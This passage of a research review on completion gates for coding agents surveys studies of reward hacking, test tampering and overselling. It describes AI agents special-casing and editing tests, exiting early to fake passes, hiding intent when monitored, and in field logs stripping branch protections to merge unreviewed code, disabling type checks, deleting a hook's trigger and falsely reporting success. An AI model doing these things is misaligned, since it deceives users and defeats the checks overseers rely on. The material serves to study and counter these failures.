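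The results probably disagree because task difficulty has a different effect in each experiment. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, so making them harder mainly makes cheating more work. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need time to understand a large project even to take a shortcut. In the other two studies, an honest solution exists, and a harder task makes it more work than the shortcut.

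Impossible demands seem to lead to more cheating than difficulty alone. All the EvilGenie problems are hard, but hardcoding was common only where the tests could reject a correct answer. Teams that run a gate therefore have a reason to fix faulty tests quickly, because a test that wrongly blocks good work also gives the agent a reason to cheat.

### Prohibitions, notices and an honest exit

Ghosh tested the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt. On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet 5.5 passed 22 with no added sentence. Telling it that an AI reviewer would read the transcript cut this to 8. Telling it that a person would review its work cut the number to 6, and so did adding "This session is recorded." A plain ban on special-casing the tests cut it to 1. On 30 solvable tasks, Sonnet 5.5 passed 28 or 29 with or without the added sentence.

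The ban named the exact method Sonnet used, which may explain why it worked so well. Ghosh also tested whether a notice just makes the agent hide its cheating, by adding a second command line and falsely telling the agent that nobody recorded it. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks in that condition and never used the second command line to write the special case.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, separated prohibition from an honest exit. Eight models worked on nine ambiguous EvilGenie problems, five times each. Some runs included a written policy against hardcoding and editing tests, some a tool for reporting a faulty test, and some both. The reward-hacking rates, from August 2026, were:

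| | No policy | Policy |
| :- | -: | -: |
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

With only a brief instruction in the prompt, and neither the policy document nor the tool, the hacking rate was 16.9%. With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped hacking. The 19 remaining cases all came from two Gemini models, and 15 of them involved edits to the test files.

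The baseline of 23.6% is higher than a random choice of models would give, because Gomez excluded six models that hacked too rarely. The exclusion doesn't affect the comparison between conditions in the same way, but that comparison may not hold for models that seldom hack.

An exit could lead agents to give up on tasks they could have solved. Gomez found no sign of this. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems without either measure and 52.5% with both. Zhong and colleagues saw a relatively small drop in performance on solvable tasks when they offered the option to stop. That drop seems worth accepting. A gate can offer the same exit by accepting "not done" as an outcome, provided it records the reason and doesn't count the task as complete.

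Asking the agent what it did also helps. When Ghosh requested a final report, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 cheating runs. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in the visible text of any of their 52 cheating runs. The request asked for anything the user should know, so a less direct question might reveal less.

### Whether tempting tasks predict ordinary use

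Zhong and colleagues treat the pass rate on impossible tasks as a measure of a model's propensity to cheat. Gabor and colleagues are more doubtful because many of those passes come from correcting a wrong test, which a user might welcome even though the instructions forbid it. They consider cheating on solvable problems more worrying, but add that programming contests may not represent other kinds of work.

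Roth and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against a single propensity to cheat. In August 2026, they ran four of the models in their study on the two older benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of the problems in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another.

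The other researchers also limit their claims. Gomez calls the evidence for generalisation only suggestive, because it rests on nine problems. Ghosh notes that the results cover one company's models on single-function tasks. Huang and colleagues warn that their findings don't show that models scheme unprompted in deployment. None of these experiments can show how often agents tamper in real sessions, because measuring that requires observing real use.

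Benchmarks also usually start each agent afresh, while a working agent may remember earlier sessions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested how such memories affect agents' behavior on ImpossibleBench in November 2026. With memories of harmless earlier sessions, the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests rose from 21% to 68%. For Claude Fable 5, it rose only from 11% to 14%.

Rates can change just as sharply between versions of a model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks with no deliberate contradictions. In September 2026, it classified 36 of 49 passes by Claude Fable 5 as violations, but only 4 of 36 by Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the counts were 71 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra.

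## Training studies in which passing is the reward

Differences between models, and between versions of one model, probably come partly from training. Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning on tasks with tests. The model attempts a task, a program runs the tests, and training makes the behaviour in passing attempts more likely. If the tests accept wrong work, training reinforces that too. It may therefore leave an agent inclined to take shortcuts to pass a completion gate.

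### One training step

A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Suppose it makes eight attempts at a hard task, each scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The update favours or discourages each attempt according to its advantage:

> advantage = (score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

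In a group of eight attempts, seven try to solve the task and fail. The eighth calls `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program with the code for success before any test has compared a result. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the eighth attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. The update then makes everything the model wrote in the eighth attempt more likely, including the exit call.

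If the model exits early in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one early exit. If each round of training doubled that 1% rate, early exits would make up 64% of attempts after six rounds. Actual growth may be less regular, and it slows once most attempts pass. When all eight attempts in a group pass, every advantage is zero, so the update doesn't reinforce any of them over the others. An honest solution also scores 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish it from an early exit in the same group.

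### How often tests accept wrong patches

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tasks where wrong patches can pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote up to three patches for each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, trying to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on the same extra inputs, and counted a task as exploitable if any patch behaved differently from the fix.

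By this measure, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were exploitable. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported 14 (28.6%), but on three of those the attacker's passing patches were just the official fix. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the rate to an average of 57.8% over three runs. Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the official fix, which a model in training wouldn't see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

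Different behaviour isn't always wrong, since an issue may allow several fixes. The rates with the excerpt fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 if only inputs described in the issue count. Some patches were still plainly exploits. One checked which function had called it and skipped the fix only inside two tests.

Rajan also examined the 5,016 agent runs used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its makers had kept these runs because the tests passed. Rajan compared 873 patches from this set with the official fixes, leaving out exact matches, and found that 19.4% behaved differently from the official fix on a case the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how Rajan combined two reviewers' verdicts. No person checked the labels. One of the wrong patches recognised the random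 numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a table.

Repairing the tests was harder than finding the gaps. Of 105 model-written tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the official fix, so adding them would have caused correct fixes to be rejected. In a run that didn't check new tests against the official fix, a model judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan later kept a new test only if the official fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data.

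### Training on leaky tests

The audit doesn't show how such tests affect a model trained on them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from the roughly 105 extra tests per task in MBPP+. Zhang repeated the comparison five times with different random seeds.

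The main result was null. On held-out tasks, the copy trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the copy trained on the original tests. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. The copy trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training, but this didn't correspond to any measurable difference in skill.

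The original tests rewarded some buggy code. About 15% of the attempts that passed them failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these attempts and found real bugs in 47.6%. Most of the others failed for different reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. In 12% of the groups where at least one attempt passed the original tests, none of the passing attempts also passed the extra tests, so the training update favoured only code that had failed the extra tests.

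Even so, the share of such passes barely changed during training, and the untrained model already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang concludes that the reward selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. One likely reason is that the errors were specific to each task. A model can earn reward for an early exit on hundreds of tasks, but a function that mishandles one input earns reward on only one exercise.

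Two other small model families showed the same pattern of rewarded errors. Runs of 800 steps showed no growth in these errors either, though only one of the two families tested had enough data for a convincing result. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, so the null result may not hold for a large agent that can search a project or change its test setup.

Zhang's experiment also suggests checking the test suites before training, which takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many of the passing ones failed the extra tests. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward bad code (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half the problem.

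### Gaming on larger software tasks

With a more capable agent working on bugs in whole projects, the problem did grow. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes seven kinds of behaviour that could earn a pass illegitimately. An automated review of training runs by the team's Qwen-Turbo model gave these rates:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
| :- | -: | -: |
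| Fits the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searches the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shapes the patch around the expected grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Alters the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looks up the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieves the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changes tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The pass rate over all runs was 60.0%. Only the two kinds of outside search were associated with above-average pass rates, possibly because the team had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut network access where a task didn't need it. Agents may also use the other behaviours mostly on hard tasks, which would lower the pass rates for those behaviours. The categories are also broad. The paper's example of changing tests is an agent that added its own test file to reproduce a bug.

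To discourage such behaviour, the team added a monitor to the training. It reads the agent's commands, file edits and network requests, and it reduces the reward when they match a known shortcut. A reviewing agent regularly examines new runs and adds any new shortcuts to the list. The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench, with the totals added here:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
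| :- | -: | -: |
| Passes with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had better test results but solved far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut, so a buyer who compared only test results would choose it. The comparison depends on the monitor's labels, so any shortcut missing from its list counts as clean work. A separate filter, which removed training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, improved results on two of the three SWE-bench versions and left the third about the same.

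### Other rewards and the case against a single verifier

The same paper reports on three other sources of reward. For web pages, a model judge scored the source code and screenshots against written criteria, and the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The team replaced this judge with one that plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, runs them in a browser and scores the results. Training with the new judge produced better pages, and their length stayed stable.

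For everyday programming, the team used logs of company engineers' reactions to a coding assistant. A model labelled 20.0% of the replies negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral, excluding opening requests. The team then trained a model to avoid the kind of work users had rejected. The trained model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same logs.

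For whole projects, an evaluating agent inspected and scored the code. Early versions often read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or rationalized test failures. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best candidate in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but a still more detailed version lowered this to 59.6%. Fine-tuning on 9,139 evaluator-approved runs gave a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random sample of the same size. Training for longer on all 19,050 unfiltered runs gave 24.8, so selection helped mainly when data was limited.

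The paper argues against relying on one verifier because a training reward needs three properties at once. It must be fast and inexpensive enough to use on a very large number of attempts, reflect what the user wants, and resist gaming. Tests are fast, inexpensive, and fairly hard to game, but they cover only part of the request. Model judges cover more, but a stronger model can learn their weaknesses. Expert reviewers can judge what the user wants and are hard to game, but they are too slow and expensive to review that many attempts. The paper therefore recommends combining verifiers and updating them as the model improves.

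In the run without the monitor, test results stayed high while passes without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. This is the strongest support for updating the reward, but it shows only one fixed reward failing during one kind of training. The claim that every fixed reward eventually fails is still a prediction.

### What else a model learns from gaming tests

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a reasoning model had learned to game the tests in its coding tasks. A second model could often detect this by reading the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. When training also penalised suspicious reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept gaming the tests. The Qwen monitor could have a similar problem because it also affects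 the reward, though actions in a log are harder to conceal than intentions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) later tested whether such training makes models more inclined to do what they believe the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task even at the expense of honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

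| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late. In a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained specifically to game tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. The o3 snapshots are not the product OpenAI released, so their figures don't describe the released model's behaviour in use.

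In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* reported that models which had learned to game coding tests also sabotaged safety research, pretended to accept their training goals, and reasoned about harmful aims. Presenting the gaming as acceptable in the training prompt largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, though the models still gamed the tests. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

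In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, modelled on ImpossibleBench, using a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat showed more misconduct in tests, including blackmail and framing a colleague. When the prompt called the cheating acceptable, they showed about as much misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

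The framing worked only in the training prompt. When the researchers taught the model the same idea beforehand, through about 56,000 invented documents, it spoke approvingly of gaming but misbehaved more after training than models that had not seen the documents. The prompt's benefit may not carry over to other models. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit.

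Two studies with small models found that the prompt can also reduce gaming after training, which matters more for a completion gate. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model trained on solutions with hard-coded test answers later wrote more correct code and gamed fewer tests if the training prompt had asked for such solutions. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models exploited a loophole almost every time while the prompt hinted at it, but almost never after the researchers removed the hint.

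*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it gives only partial protection against gaming in reinforcement learning. The paper also cites evidence that a statement worded like the training prompt can trigger misbehaviour even when it means the opposite. A team that adds "do not game the tests" to its instructions should therefore measure the effect on its own agent.

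### When a gate becomes training data

Training can also produce low-quality work without any cheating. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that guessed which tests an evaluation would run, wrote a few easy ones and stopped as soon as those passed. They exploited no loophole, so a monitor for cheating would have had nothing to flag. Fu gives no measurements but says that a simple loop forcing the agent to continue helped a lot. A completion gate can also force an agent to continue if its checks are harder than the ones the agent chose.

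A gate used only at deployment doesn't update the model, so passing it with a hard-coded answer doesn't make the agent more likely to do so in later sessions, unless a memory file or something else carries over. The training studies therefore give no evidence that working behind a weak gate makes an agent worse. They also can't show how a particular product will behave, because its developer may have used different rewards and added safety training.

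If a team later fine-tunes a model on every run its gate accepted, the gate's false accepts become examples of good work. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from runs selected because they passed, and the Qwen Team trained on 125,528 logged work sessions. In the earlier retry example, a quarter of the accepted work was wrong after ten attempts. Before training on such logs, a team should run the patches through stricter tests that the agent never saw, and remove runs in which the agent changed the checks or looked up the answer.

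## Observation of agents in real use

Session logs and public pull requests give a better idea than laboratory tampering rates of how often agents misreport their work or weaken a check in practice. However, each source records only part of what happened.

### Overselling and evasion in 8,600 sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, is the most direct measurement so far. It covers about 8,600 coding sessions. More than half come from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest come from Transluce's own work.

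A model judge looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete or better verified than the session's record supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or check without the user's permission, which includes check tampering and skipping a review that the project's rules require.

| Sessions | Behaviour | Sessions judged | Severe cases | All cases |
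| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 1.8% | 34.7% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 1.9% | 14.7% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 3,627 | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.0% | 0.7% |

A case is severe if it is flagrant or consequential. Reading a failed test and reporting success is flagrant, and so is inventing a reviewer's approval. Sending unreviewed code to production or to the team's main branch is consequential. An honest misreading of a log doesn't count as severe. A case still counts if it is later corrected, and an agent that admits bypassing a check still counts as evading it.

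The milder cases therefore include conduct some developers would hardly notice. One agent, asked to create a pull request, committed its changes with `--no-verify`, which skips the project's commit hooks. No hook had blocked the commit, and the change still had to go through review. Another agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login it couldn't get past. The judge's instructions call the second case borderline. The 34.7% is best understood as the share of sessions in which an agent claimed more than it had evidence for, not as a rate of deliberate deception.

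The judge was Claude Opus 5, which followed detailed scoring instructions. Claude Fable drafted these from a description of each behaviour and some annotated sessions. The researchers edited the draft by hand, tried it on 100 random sessions, read the cases flagged as severe, and compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

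This procedure removes false alarms from the severe cases but doesn't recover severe cases that the judge missed. Omissions are especially easy to miss because the judge has to search the whole session for something that isn't there, such as a required reviewer that the agent never started before calling a change ready to merge. The severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The milder rates could be wrong in either direction, because the second model examined only severe verdicts and Transluce reports no error rates for the judge.

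The 1.9% evasion rate is a share of all SWE-chat sessions, many of which contain no review or check that an agent could evade, so the rate among sessions with a gate must be higher. However, 41 of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, and no other user had more than six. That user's sessions contained explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Without those 41 cases, the overall rate would be about 1.1%.

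Comparisons between models are unreliable for a similar reason. The judge found overselling in 62.2% of 37 sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.4% of 46 sessions with Claude Opus 4.7. These samples are small, but the main problem is that people use different models for different tasks and under different rules, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. The same judge found evasion about twenty times as often in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, so the setting can matter a great deal. A fair comparison would give each model the same tasks.

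### Cases that involve tests and claims of completion

In one severe case, a project's main branch required an approving review and a passing automatic check. After the check passed, the agent told the user it was merging. It then removed both requirements, merged the change and restored the requirements, and the merge triggered a deployment. The agent had bypassed the human review, but a log of test results would show nothing wrong because the tests had passed.

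Another agent wrote a loop that added `@ts-nocheck`, a comment that turns off type checking, to the top of TypeScript files in two directories. In its reasoning, it considered fixing the errors but chose the comment as the quicker option. A third agent had instructions to coordinate other agents and leave the coding to them. When a hook stopped it from making changes itself, it deleted the hook's trigger. Transluce counts all of these as monitor evasion and gives no separate rate for suppressed warnings or disabled tests.

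The agents often described such bypasses as "pragmatic", especially for small changes. In the experiments, a test that rejected correct work gave agents a reason to cheat, but in these sessions the reason was often just that the required process seemed out of proportion to the task. If a two-line correction has to go through the same lengthy process as a new feature, a lighter gate for small changes may remove some of the motive.

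Agents also claimed that failing tests were unrelated to their change or had already been failing, but they seldom checked. If such a claim is true, the gate has produced a false reject. The gate can check whether tests were already failing by running them on the code from before the agent started. It could then block only on new failures and report the old ones separately.

### What developers notice

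Transluce's judge can identify a problem without a complaint from the user, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted only problems that a developer objected to or corrected. Its 20,574 sessions include 5,785 from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't fully independent. GPT-5.4 extracted possible episodes, and a second pass discarded almost half of them, leaving 16,118. Two people judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

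In 22.58% of the episodes (about 3,640), the agent misreported the state of its own work, such as by saying that tests or a deployment had succeeded when the next message showed otherwise. Even if each one occurred in a different session, they would affect at most 18% of sessions. In over a quarter of these episodes, the agent also violated an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when a required file was missing.

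Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems per user message fell while the share involving inaccurate reports rose, so inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more common. The rise in share is also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyse command-line and code-editor sessions separately. Inaccurate reports make up 26.66% of problems on the command line and 20.36% in editors, and command-line sessions became more common over the period, which may explain part of the rise.

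Agents rarely corrected themselves before anyone objected. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after an objection and 2.99% with the agent fixing it unprompted. The method exaggerates this contrast because it looks for objections. It also misses every false claim that the developer believed, which are the ones a completion gate most needs to catch.

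### Tests in agents' pull requests

Pull requests are easier to collect than sessions, and they show what the agent finally submitted. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

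Most of this rise came from OpenAI's Codex. The January figure covers 412 pull requests, all by the agent Devin, and in July still only 34% of Devin's pull requests touched a test file. Codex entered the data in May, when 31% of its pull requests touched a test file. By July that share had reached 58%, and Codex made more than two-thirds of all the pull requests. Codex's output changed markedly, but the figures don't show that agents in general came to write more tests.

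Haque and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the tests. By their definition, a pull request that loosens an existing test counts as one with tests. Merge rates were mostly similar with and without tests, except for Devin, whose pull requests merged 44.1% of the time with tests and 60.6% without.

Dipongkor and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured what share of the lines changed by agents were run by tests. Existing tests ran 61.5% of these lines in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests increased this coverage in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python cases. A gate that only checks whether a test file changed would therefore accept many tests that don't increase coverage of the changed lines. Such tests can still be useful, for instance by checking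 a result that earlier tests ignored.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) warn in *All Smoke, No Alarm* that gates that check only for test files overestimate verification, because a test file may contain no assertions. Agents may also test mocks, which are objects that imitate another part of the program, instead of the real system. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that, among commits that touched tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 28% of other commits in the same projects. Mocks are often appropriate, for example to avoid charging a real credit card, so this difference alone doesn't show that the agents' tests are worse.

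### Edited tests and build settings

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides the best human baseline for test edits. The study covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, and 18,375 of those pull requests showed traces of a coding agent. Every project had at least ten pull requests with such traces and ten without, so agents could be compared with people in the same project.

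In a typical project, and for changes of the same size, 55.0% of pull requests with agents changed test code, compared with 45.8% of those without. When all the projects were pooled, the figures were nearly equal, at 60.1% and 59.4%, because agents were more active in projects that test less. The same problem could distort any study that pools projects, including most of the research on agents' pull requests.

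When an agent took part, about 7 to 10 more of every 100 comparable pull requests added a test, 5 to 8 fewer modified one, and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. The lower rate of deletion is some evidence against agents routinely deleting tests to get their changes through, but it could also mean that they leave outdated tests in place. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. A gate that reports only failures would not flag those tests to the agent.

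The study's most direct measure of weakening is a modified test that loses all its assertions. This happened to 458 test methods in pull requests with agents (0.79% of those modified) and to 1,658 in the others (0.49%). The overall rate is higher with agents, but within a typical project it is lower. The cases cluster in a few projects, and in seven of them agents lost assertions clearly more often than people did. Some losses may be harmless, because a developer can move an assertion into a shared helper function. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

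That caution seems right for two further reasons. All the pull requests had been merged, so the data leave out any weakened test that a reviewer caught. Counting lost assertions also misses tampering that keeps an assertion but defeats its purpose, such as changing an expected value from 4 to 5, as an agent might do on ImpossibleBench.

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 8,031 agent pull requests that touched configuration files. The files that control automatic builds and checks made up 3.25% of the agents' changes. Builds succeeded in 75.59% of runs after changes to these files and in 74.87% of runs after other changes. Ghaleb takes this as a sign that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. However, removing a failing check can also make a build succeed. Measuring tampering would require comparing which checks ran before and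 after each change.

### Why maintainers reject pull requests

Maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, according to two comparisons summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). One found lower acceptance for agents within the same popular projects. The other found that pull requests created with Claude Code were merged less often than those the same developers wrote without it in the same projects. This rules out individual differences as the explanation, but developers may give the agent different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

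The rejection rate depends on which pull requests a study includes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 4,274 rejections among 11,048 closed agent pull requests (38.7%). *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts 1,497 among 3,225 proposed fixes (46.4%). The second study excludes Codex, which had the highest merge rate in Haque and colleagues' data, so the higher rejection rate is unsurprising.

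*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) labelled 600 rejected pull requests by hand. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, most of the rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. A separate automated classification found mainly functional failures, but it covered only rejections with review comments, which probably excludes most abandoned pull requests. From a sample of 306 rejections, the study of proposed fixes identified 14 reasons, which *VeeReview* (2026) lists under four headings: relevance, implementation, technical issues and provider issues.

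A completion gate could have caught the failing builds and tests before submission. It would not have stopped duplicates or unwanted features, because such work can be correct and pass every test. A rejected pull request is therefore not necessarily faulty, let alone evidence of gaming.

It is also hard to tell which reasons for rejection are unique to agents. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each of five agents and 109 from people. The reasons can be compared, but the combined agent sample is five times as large. A reason behind 1% of rejections in every group would almost certainly appear among the 545 agent cases but would be missing from the human sample about one time in three, so finding a rare reason only among the agents would be weak evidence of a difference.

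Acceptance also does not prove that a person judged the work to be good. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in projects with both kinds of pull request, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but AI agents alone had reviewed more than half of those. Only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests therefore show any human review, though maintainers may have read others without commenting. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 43.1% to 56.2% of agents' pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files merged without outside review.

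Acceptance also varies by task and project. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports rates from 84.0% for routine chores down to 55.4% for performance improvements. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), maintainers of library projects accepted 87% of Codex's performance fixes, while maintainers of programming languages accepted 56%. A team that introduces a gate and sees its merge rate rise should first check whether its mix of tasks has changed.

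### What a causal estimate would need

None of these studies can show how a completion gate affects an agent's work, because nobody assigned the gates at random. Careful teams may add gates and also write better instructions, while other teams may add gates after a run of bad changes, so a simple comparison could make gates look more helpful or more harmful than they are. For example, the SWE-chat user with 41 severe cases had explicit review rules and far more recorded violations than anyone else, partly because there were rules to violate.

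Public data are also unrepresentative. The session studies rely largely on developers who chose to publish their logs, and most of the pull-request studies use popular open-source projects. A company with paid reviewers and compulsory checks may have fewer problems, or its agents may just have more checks to evade.

A randomised trial could separate the gate's effect from these differences. The harness would randomly assign each new task to run with or without the gate, keeping the model, instructions and spending limit the same. If the agent remembers earlier sessions, the harness should randomly assign whole projects instead, because what the agent learns with the gate could affect its later work without it.

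The analysis has to include every assigned task, even those that never produce a pull request. If a gate stopped the agent from submitting its worst work, the remaining pull requests would look better even if the agent solved no additional tasks. A comparison of merged work alone, like the one by Milanese and colleagues, can't detect this effect.

The trial also needs a measure of success independent of the gate. Maintainers could review the work without knowing which tasks had the gate, and held-out tests could check the code's behaviour. Later reverts and bug reports would reveal some faults that both had missed. A full log of the agent's actions would help reviewers distinguish gaming of the gate from honest mistakes.

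Where randomisation isn't possible, a team could introduce the gate in different projects at different times and compare the changes. Milanese and colleagues describe a similar study by He and colleagues, which compared projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with matched projects that didn't. Development sped up only temporarily, while static-analysis warnings and code complexity stayed higher. This design controls for stable differences between projects, but it can still mislead if something else changes when teams adopt a gate.

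Rare outcomes would require a large trial. Detecting a fall in severe overselling from 1.8% to 0.9% of sessions, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, would take about 2,600 sessions in each group. The true number would be higher because sessions by the same user tend to resemble one another. More common failures could be studied in a much smaller trial. Detecting a fall from 12% to 6% in the share of tasks that end in a wrong delivery would take about 350 tasks in each group.

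## Reports from teams that run gates

Several companies have described in engineering blogs how their gates work, and they often explain how bad work got past a gate and what they changed afterwards. One clear case can show that a failure happens, but not how often, because the companies choose which cases to publish and hardly any of them report results for similar work without the gate. Most of these companies also sell coding agents or use the posts to recruit engineers.

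### How much to block

Spotify uses agents to make changes across thousands of software components. In December 2025, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranked the ways these agents can fail. An agent that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance, and one whose pull request fails the automatic checks wastes an engineer's time. The worst outcome is a pull request that passes the checks but is wrong, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of others.

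Spotify's gate consists of verifiers, programs that format, build and test the code. Each verifier activates depending on the repository's contents. For example, a `pom.xml` file in the main folder activates the verifier for Maven, a Java build tool. The agent sees only one general tool for checking its work and doesn't know which verifiers are behind it. The verifiers save space in the agent's context by returning only the relevant error messages, or a very short message on success. The agent can call the tool at any time, and a `Stop` hook runs all the relevant verifiers before Claude Code can open a pull request. If one fails, Claude Code doesn't open the pull request and the user gets an error message.

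At Spotify, a model judge compares the change with the original prompt after the verifiers finish. Spotify added the judge because some agents went beyond the request, for instance by refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. Across thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter of them, and the agent corrected its course in about half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight with an unresolved veto. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so it's unclear how many vetoes were right. The company also reports that agents without these feedback loops often produce code that doesn't work, but it gives no figures.

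A team at OpenAI uses far fewer gates that block merges. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product written entirely by Codex, with about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests after five months. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the work until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Lopopolo reports "minimal blocking merge gates" and argues that when agents produce work much faster than people can attend to it, fixing mistakes takes little effort, while waiting causes long delays. Lopopolo adds that this policy would be irresponsible for a team with less output.

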